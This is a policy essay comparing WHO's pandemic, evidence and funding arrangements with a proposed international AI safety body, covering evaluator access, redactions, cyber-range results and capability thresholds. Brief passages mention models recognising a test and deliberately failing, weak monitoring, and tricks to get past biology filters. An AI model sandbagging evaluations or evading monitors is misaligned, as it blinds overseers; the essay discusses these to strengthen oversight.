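After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011. Countries promised to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that wants those viruses from WHO's laboratory network must sign a contract with WHO.

Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list. They can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, make similar commitments for antivirals, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. According to KEI (2023), a group that works on access to medicines, vaccine makers' contracts generally combine donations with reserved supplies. Makers of diagnostic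 tests choose from less demanding options.

Companies that use the network also pay for it. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* puts their contributions at $28 million a year in total, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Part of the money helps countries prepare, and WHO keeps part for the next pandemic. By the framework's fifteenth anniversary, WHO had collected $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts, according to *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses of vaccine in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would get about 440 million, enough to give one dose to just under a third of Africa's population.

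Anne Huvos, who heads the framework's secretariat, describes it as the first global bargain of this kind in public health, and still the only one in operation (*Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*). The framework has brought in money, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested the promises to supply vaccine. A government could stop a factory on its territory from exporting. In 2009, Australia made its main manufacturer supply Australians before filling an American order.

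The framework has also had to deal with companies that could benefit from a virus without receiving it. In 2019 the Assembly amended the standard contract's terms so that some indirect uses of a virus also require a contract (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2022). The change covered manufacturers that hired someone else to work with the virus. A company that can design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence is harder to cover because it never needs the sample.

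### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

Covid-19 led governments to try the same bargain for other diseases. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them. At least half of that would be donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. The details are left to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

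The annex was due in May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system that includes a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They disagree about who holds the samples and data, on what terms others can use them, and when a company's obligations begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

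In September, one of the Pandemic Agreement's negotiators warned that delay could endanger the whole process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). By October, member states were still discussing which pathogens the PABS system should cover and whether to leave out influenza, which has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, they repeated their aim of finishing the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

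IFPMA's *pandemic preparedness* describes a declaration in which drug manufacturers pledge to reserve part of their production for priority groups in poorer countries. The pledge is not a contract, so WHO could not hold a company to it. Most of the promises AI developers have made are similarly non-binding.

### WHO's rules on dealing with industry

A body that depends on companies for information also has to stop them from shaping its advice. In 2016 the Assembly adopted a single set of rules for WHO's dealings with companies, charities and universities. WHO examines a partner's interests before working with it and publishes a register of the organisations it deals with. It does not accept staff on loan from companies, and it refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries.

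WHO has a particular reason to exclude the tobacco industry. In 2000 a committee of experts reported that cigarette companies had spent years trying to undermine WHO's work, partly by secretly paying consultants and scientists. The committee relied on internal papers that American lawsuits had forced the companies to release. Those papers also showed that a lawyer for one of the companies wrote in 1963 that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told the US Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

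An AI body could not exclude developers in the same way, because nobody else has the models, logs and test results it needs. WHO's rule for drug companies is a better fit. They may supply information for guidelines but not join the decisions. This rule is harder to apply when some of the experts work for technology companies, as on the UN Scientific Panel. The tobacco papers show that the most revealing evidence may come from courts and employees rather than from official submissions. WHO can already act on unofficial outbreak reports without naming the source. An AI body should have the same right, and national law would have to protect employees who report to it.

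### What outside evaluators can see

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders get access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls "employee-like" access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with internal access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

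Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower, and each has a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

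| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests and transcripts |
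| Redaction | Anthropic may redact within set categories and decides what falls in them | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing based only on talks with employees, unless OpenAI confirms it | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

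Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo cannot verify this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

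Assessors may also have trouble hearing from a company's engineers. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). By early December, Apollo had said that the limits might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

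Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI covers computing and workspace but pays Transluce nothing else. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It also states that its access is not "employee-like". An international AI safety body could reasonably require every assessor to disclose this much, since the disclosure places almost no burden on developers.

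### What the public learns from deeper access

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outsiders with more access find more but can publish a smaller share of it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reader with only Anthropic's summary could not have spotted the miscount, much as readers of the published Tamiflu trials could not have known what the unpublished trials contained.

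Another review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much deeper access for this assessment, and Anthropic could not veto its findings. However, METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

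METR could still state its main conclusions and describe, at least in outline, every redaction that affected them. In a companion review, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). A government could act on these findings. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

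The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks this gives safety standards a weak basis (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). The field has no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, so auditors cannot check a company against a known method. Researchers have to develop the methods first, which is difficult if they cannot see each other's evidence. A panel using GRADE would have the same problem, because it needs to read studies in order to rate them.

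### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a report explaining how to get past a model's biology filters would help the people the filters are meant to stop. Evaluators are also targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treats both incidents as near misses. Such attacks are a good argument for having evaluators work on the developer's premises instead of sending copies of its files to an office in Geneva.

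METR reports that Anthropic redacted its November assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. A company would want to protect such information for commercial reasons anyway, but there is also a safety reason, since disclosing a training method that makes models improve faster could intensify the race between developers. That reason does not justify hiding an embarrassing accident, a weak monitoring system or a test that the developer ran badly. In all these cases the developer decides or strongly influences what is published, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding information for honest reasons.

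When Europe's medicines regulator publishes the trial reports behind a new drug, the manufacturer proposes redactions and the regulator decides whether to accept them. This is better than the arrangement at OpenAI, where disputes over redactions go to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will give that committee its unredacted findings. An international AI body could provide a few trusted readers from outside the company to compare the full report with the public one and state whether the redactions were justified and whether the published conclusions still followed. Developers would have to agree to this unless governments required it.

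### What an AI body could offer developers

Influenza vaccine makers signed contracts because they needed viruses. AI developers don't need anything comparable from an international body, so it would have to offer them another reason to sign.

The most promising offer an international body could make to developers is a single test that many countries accept. Suppose that 20 governments each want four weeks with a new model to test whether it helps people develop dangerous pathogens, and each sends five people. A hundred outsiders would handle the model with its filters turned off, and the developer would have to support 80 weeks of testing. If the governments all accepted the results of one test, five people could do the work in four weeks, which would save the developer time and leave far fewer people able to leak the model's secrets.

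With a manufacturer's consent, WHO shares its confidential assessment of a prequalified drug with national regulators, who promise to keep it secret and aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the drug. Regulators still make their own decisions, but they don't have to repeat all the work. Small countries benefit most, because a manufacturer might not otherwise bother to apply there. A similar arrangement for AI would let a regulator in Nairobi read a full evaluation that it could not have obtained alone.

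Legal certainty could also attract developers. A country might presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model passed the international test. Only national law can grant this presumption, not the international body. A generous presumption could protect a developer that passed the test but ignored a danger the test did not cover. A sensible law would withdraw the protection from any developer that hid relevant evidence from the evaluators.

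Governments also know things that developers do not, such as which foreign agencies are trying to steal models. In 2025 Anthropic and the American nuclear security agency built a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The company could not easily have checked such a filter alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But a government is much more likely to share secrets with a domestic company than with an organisation with 190 members. Companies would therefore get this help mainly from national institutes, and the international body could do little more than pass on warnings that a government had already cleared for release.

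None of these benefits gives an AI body as much leverage over developers as the influenza network has over vaccine makers. A company that refuses WHO's contract cannot get viruses from the network, but a developer that refuses an international test loses only some convenience as long as it can still sell its model. If several large markets made access for evaluators a condition of sale, a single international test would become much more valuable. Some developers may welcome a role for governments. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

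### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' files, so anyone with enough computing power can test the models without the developer's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for such releases, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models when it came out in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. An AI body could run a novice trial on such a model with the filters removed, publish all its evidence and let other laboratories repeat the work. If the model clearly helped novices, the body would have good reason to suspect that the leading closed models could too, and perhaps had been able to for months.

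When a developer releases an open model, criminals can get the files on the same day as the evaluators. The developer cannot withdraw them, see who uses them or supply logs after an incident. The safety body would also have less to bargain with, as WHO does when a company can work from a public genetic sequence. A rule on open models would therefore have to require testing before release, while the developer still controls access.

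Even a fully open model reveals little about what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and from weak monitoring of those models. An AI body could learn a great deal about pathogens and hacking from published files, but it would need people inside the company to learn about dangers that arise before release.

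## Whether an international body can keep pace with AI

A common objection to a WHO for AI is that its advice would always be about last year's models. Even evaluators with good access to a company need time to finish their work, and the models keep changing in the meantime. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, before publishing their estimate of how fast the company's models were improving, and that is quick compared with most of WHO's work.

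### How long WHO's procedures take

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing influenza vaccine strains | Twice a year, at a meeting of a few days |
| Emergency guideline | One to three months |
| Standard guideline | About nine months to two years, sometimes longer |
| International Health Regulations of 2005 | Ten years to adoption, twelve until they took effect |
| Eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases | Twelve years to adoption, about fifteen until it took effect |

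The guideline times are roughly what WHO's handbook for guideline development allows. WHO tried out its emergency procedure in 2006, when governments wanted advice on drugs for H5N1 bird flu. Schünemann and colleagues, who worked on that guideline, reported in 2007 that it took a month to assemble a team and five weeks to review the evidence and write a draft. The panel then met for two days, and a manuscript was ready ten days later.

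The IHR revision took ten years, from the World Health Assembly's request in 1995 to its adoption of the text in 2005. Governments negotiated for only part of that time. Progress was slow until SARS made the matter urgent in 2003. WHO circulated a draft in January 2004, and governments agreed on a final version 16 months later.

Other international bodies are no faster at this kind of work. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a full cycle of reports, and governments spent more than three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement without finishing its annex.

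### How fast frontier AI is changing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

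AISI then tested models on Zero Energy, a much harder network. Its designers put it through a security review and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

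The result is limited because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, less than eight months passed between the first success on the small network and consistent success on the hardest one. Once a model passes a test every time, the test can't measure whether the next model is better.

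The Decoder also reports that, according to AISI, models increasingly gain hacking ability from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without special training. A safety body would therefore have to test every new general-purpose model for hacking ability, which would add to its workload.

AI progress may be accelerating. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and that the figure for all developers together is 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the central estimate is right, a body that based its timetable on Anthropic's progress in 2024 and 2025 would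 be planning for about half the actual speed.

### What happens during a review

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's latest estimate, in which this length doubles every 3.6 months. Over a review lasting *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

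*2^(t ÷ 3.6)*

If the length of task that the best AI model can do doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times during a 12-month review, which is roughly a tenfold increase. It would grow from 8 hours at the start of the review to about 80 hours, or two working weeks, at the end. During a 4-week review, it would grow only from 8 hours to about 9.5.

The next table includes some other durations and also shows the results for a doubling time of seven months, which was METR's estimate in March 2025.

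| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.26 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 11 weeks (the bird flu guideline) | 0.7 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months (about the gap between influenza meetings) | 1.7 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months (a slow standard guideline) | 6.7 | 100-fold | 11-fold |

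The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a 10% change, the increase over 12 months would be between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth factors above are therefore more reliable than any starting point, such as 8 hours.

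The practical meaning of this growth is less clear. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, with clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models do worse on messier work, and that a 2-hour task is one that a newcomer to the project could finish in 2 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

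*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because the benchmark figures were converted from a different index, not measured directly by METR. Still, a gap this large suggests that a benchmark task length of "80 hours" is not equivalent to two weeks of an employee's job.

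Risk does not have to grow with task length. A model that can complete programming tasks ten times as long does not necessarily give a novice better advice on keeping cells alive, and it does not change how many people want to cause an epidemic. But risk can also grow faster than task length. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 3% (0.9³² = 0.034) to 72%. The doubling time of task length is therefore useful for judging how outdated a review will be when it comes out, but not for predicting when a particular danger will arrive.

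### Fixed procedures with changing content

Supporters of an international body can reply that WHO responds to changes in a virus without renegotiating its rules. Each February and September, experts from its influenza network review circulating viruses and recommend strains for the next northern and southern winter vaccines. Governments have accepted this process, so they do not vote on each strain. In 2023 the experts advised dropping one of the four usual strains because no laboratory had confirmed it in circulation since March 2020. Manufacturers could act on that advice without a new agreement between states.

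The influenza system also has a weakness that would matter for AI. Its decisions take months to carry out, which makes deciding quickly less useful. Manufacturers need around six months to make the vaccine, so the experts have to predict which viruses will be common by then. One of the main viruses changed after the February 2014 meeting, and the following winter the vaccine reduced Americans' risk of seeing a doctor for influenza by only about 19%.

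A full revision of WHO's disease classification takes more than a decade, but WHO keeps some codes empty so that it can add new diseases sooner. It assigned one to Covid-19 on 31 January 2020, a month after its staff first learned of the outbreak. A classification of AI incidents could also include spare codes, so that new types of incident could be added without waiting for a full revision.

The closest precedent for an AI panel is WHO's "living" guideline on Covid-19 drugs, which it updated as new trials appeared. WHO published the first version on 2 September 2020, eleven weeks after researchers running a British trial announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. In November it advised against the antiviral remdesivir, five weeks after the first results from its own Solidarity trial. By the end of 2023 it had issued more than a dozen versions. The updates were fast partly because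 each covered only one drug or a few, so WHO's panel did not have to reconsider all its earlier advice on Covid-19.

This speed took a lot of work. University researchers searched continuously for new trials, and at least two people checked each one. Clinicians, specialists in research methods and former patients met to agree on the recommendations. Outside reviewers and WHO's review committee then examined the text. WHO relied on MAGIC, a Norwegian non-profit organisation, for much of the coordination, and the published versions list dozens of contributors. Australia updated a similar guideline weekly at first, but the work ended in mid-2023 when government funding ran out. An AI body would need money for staff every year, even in years when no alarming new model appeared.

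Continuous updating did not always keep up with the virus either. WHO recommended one antibody treatment in September 2021 and another in January 2022. The Omicron variant, which emerged between those dates, made the first largely ineffective, and later forms of Omicron weakened the second. The FDA restricted the first treatment in January 2022. WHO restricted it in March and advised strongly against both in September. WHO's panel had to consider which variants were circulating in many countries, but patients could have received an ineffective drug in the meantime.

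### Which functions suit continuous updating

This approach works best for shared evidence. An AI panel could maintain a list of separate findings, each with its own certainty rating, date and models. If a new trial showed that current models helped novices grow a virus, the panel would revise only the finding on that question. At the pace of the remdesivir update, the revision would take five weeks, during which the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, would grow by about a quarter. The panel would still have to wait for the trial's results, and the Boston researchers did not publish theirs until the year after their laboratory work. Some of an AI body's funding should therefore go to arranging laboratories and ethics approval for trials before the next model arrives.

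Common measurement is harder to update because results from a new test can't be directly compared with old ones. The influenza system has the same difficulty. When experts choose a new strain, laboratories have to make new reference materials to measure the vaccine's strength, which usually takes two or three months. AI tests need replacing more often. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months, and in May 2026 METR warned that its own tasks could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours.

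Evaluators also have limited time. A METR evaluation of task length usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. GPT-5.5 was among the recent models without a published figure, even though it was one of the first two to take over AISI's small test network. Several national institutes could share the work, each responsible for certain tests. They should start building a harder test while the current one still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and keep it secret until they need it. They would have to pay for tests that may go unused for months, but AISI's experience suggests that the tests will be needed before long.

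Letting experts make updates works least well for minimum requirements. Experts can change the strains recommended for flu vaccines without placing a new duty on any government, but a stricter rule on AI testing would burden particular companies and countries. Governments can take years to agree on new duties. The latest amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect about three years after governments submitted their proposals in 2022.

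States have occasionally agreed in advance to let a treaty's requirements change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a large majority of members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This arrangement worked for a short list of substances that a few companies made and could replace. Governments are unlikely to give an AI body similar power over a technology they consider vital to their economies and armies, except perhaps for a few narrow dangers, such as AI helping people make pathogens.

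### Rules triggered by a capability

Rules would need fewer changes if they applied to any model with a certain capability instead of naming particular models. The 2005 International Health Regulations covered Covid-19, a disease nobody knew about when governments wrote them, because they use general questions. A rule from April 2026 that named Claude Mythos Preview would not have applied to GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but one covering any model that can take over a hardened network would have.

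Developers already set themselves rules of this kind. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. While preparing Astra, the company said it could not rule out this level and had expanded testing of its safeguards. It is sensible to act when a model may have reached a threshold, because a developer that waited for proof would have no safeguards ready once it had that proof.

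The weakness is that the developer decides when its model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders may disagree, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An international rule would need someone other than the developer to decide.

Most laws instead use the computing power that went into training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test. But better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Laws could combine the two kinds of threshold, using computing power to decide which models must be tested and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

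For hacking, such a rule could work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on lasting text. For example, any model that can take over a hardened company network without human help must have strict limits on who may use it without safeguards.
2. An expert committee decides which network counts as hardened and replaces the test when it becomes outdated.
3. A national institute tests each new model that exceeds the limit on computing power.
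4. The duty applies as soon as the institute can no longer rule out the capability.

The committee would also have to decide how many attempts to require. Suppose that a model counts as capable if it succeeds at least once in ten runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9¹⁰). With 30 runs, that chance falls to 4%. AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. If that is the price of one run, 30 runs would cost about $5,000, far less than the damage from a missed warning. More runs would not help if the model recognised the test and deliberately failed, or if the testers used a poor set-up.

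Capability thresholds can also become too strict. Limiting access to one developer's model protects fewer people once companies have fixed the flaws the model can find, or similar models are free to download. Like WHO's temporary recommendations, requirements tied to an AI capability could expire, perhaps after a year, unless the expert committee renewed them. Leaving renewal to a consensus of governments would be riskier, because one country could end a useful safeguard by refusing to agree.

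## Rivalry between states, consent and funding

Governments have to agree to an international body before it can test models or update rules, and they have to keep paying for it. Critics of the WHO comparison argue that agreement and funding were always easier to get for health, because every government wants to stop diseases such as cholera, whereas a leading AI industry brings a country wealth and military power. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to withhold what they know from an AI body, or to stay out of it. Since most frontier models come from those two countries, the body might then achieve very little.

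AI gives states more to compete over than health does, as critics argue, but health has seen more rivalry than they suggest. Rival states may still share an interest in preventing some of AI's dangers.

### Why rivals cooperated on smallpox

The Cold War disrupted WHO's membership in 1949, a year after WHO began work, when the Soviet Union announced that it was leaving and its allies followed. WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving, so WHO listed them as inactive members and kept their seats open. Most of them returned in the later 1950s, and in 1958 the Soviet Union proposed the eradication of smallpox.

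Both superpowers stood to gain from eradicating smallpox. The United States had had no smallpox cases since 1949, but it still spent around $150 million a year on vaccinating people and checking travellers. The Soviet Union lay close to Asian countries where the disease was common, and a traveller returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow in the winter of 1959–60. The intensified campaign of 1967 to 1979 cost about $300 million, roughly what the United States alone had been spending on protection every two years. Even so, the Assembly approved the first $2.4 million in 1966 with only two votes to spare, after several of the largest contributors objected.

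The virus also made cooperation easier. It had no animal host, nearly every case produced a visible rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could go house to house with a photograph of the rash, ask whether anyone had seen it, and vaccinate the people around each case. Outsiders could check the results in the same way. Neither superpower had to reveal anything about its industry or weapons, and neither gained an advantage.

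Cooperation was much harder when states wanted to keep the smallpox virus. After eradication, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union. WHO's experts recommended destroying those samples too, with a first deadline in 1993. The Assembly has repeatedly postponed the decision, and the American and Russian governments still keep the virus, officially for research, though they let WHO teams inspect both laboratories for biosafety.

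The best subjects for an AI body would share the features of smallpox eradication. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a trick that gets past the biology filters of most AI models, and also a training method that makes models much better at programming. Telling Chinese developers about the trick would help them fix a weakness that could lead to an epidemic anywhere, including in the United States, but telling them about the training method would reduce America's lead. Political scientists call this second concern a problem of relative gains, in which a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits a rival more.

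The two kinds of information cannot always be separated. A good test of hacking ability, for example, also helps a developer train a model that is better at hacking. But a body that began with pathogens and with models anyone can download would ask the rivals to give up fairly little.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives the official reasons as WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. Rivalry with China was part of the dispute. The US government complained of unfair payments, and Polskie Radio reports that the United States gave over $1.2 billion in 2022–23, compared with just over $156 million from China. WHO (2026) replied that the decision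 made the United States and the world less safe, and credited the country with a large part in eradicating smallpox.

When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed. The government gave notice but did not pay. Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put the debt at over $130 million, while Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reports about $260 million. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO maintains that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays, but it has no way to collect the money.

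The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. The secretaries of state and health argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which leaves WHO's recommendations non-binding. The rejection was still legal, because the regulations let states opt out of amendments. If an AI body had the same provision for new rules, the country with the most frontier developers could opt out just as easily.

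The loss of American money hurt WHO badly. 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026) reports that WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* also describes a reduction of a quarter, and says WHO still lacks a substantial part of the money for even the smaller budget. In September 2026, however, Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026)).

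In May 2025 China pledged an extra $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, which would replace roughly a sixth of the about $600 million a year the United States had been giving. 林 reports that 17 months later nobody could find a record of any payment.

WHO could still raise an alarm quickly after losing its largest donor. It declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026 within 12 days of its first alert. The cuts probably do more damage to slower work, such as training laboratory staff.

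### Earmarked money and independence

WHO was vulnerable because so much of its income was voluntary. Compulsory dues once covered most of its budget, but governments froze them in the 1980s and 1990s, and by the early 2020s dues covered less than a fifth. The rest came from governments, foundations and other donors, who tied most of it to particular projects. The Gates Foundation gave more than $800 million in 2022–23, far more than most states.

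When the United States withdrew from the WHO, it left its dues unpaid. It had also promised $490 million in voluntary contributions for 2024–25, for purposes including health emergencies and tuberculosis (*US officially out of WHO, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars unpaid*). If the dues came to $260 million, the United States had never been legally obliged to give nearly two thirds of the missing money.

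Earmarking affects independence even when no donor tries to change a finding. WHO's members may vote for a balanced programme, but donors fund the parts they like and leave the rest waiting for funds. Heart disease, cancer and other non-communicable diseases cause about three quarters of deaths worldwide, yet they attract relatively little donor money. An AI body with the same kind of income might have plenty of money for work on deepfakes and almost none for testing whether models deceive their developers, because no donor had chosen to fund those tests.

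Governments are trying to fix this at WHO. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues in stages to cover half of the basic budget by 2030–31, and they have since approved two increases of 20%. Dues should cover about a quarter of the budget for 2026–27, though part of that improvement comes from a smaller budget.

From the start, an AI body could limit any one contributor to 10% of its income and keep a reserve worth a year's spending, so that losing one contributor would not force it to dismiss staff. It could also refuse earmarked gifts except for equipment and training.

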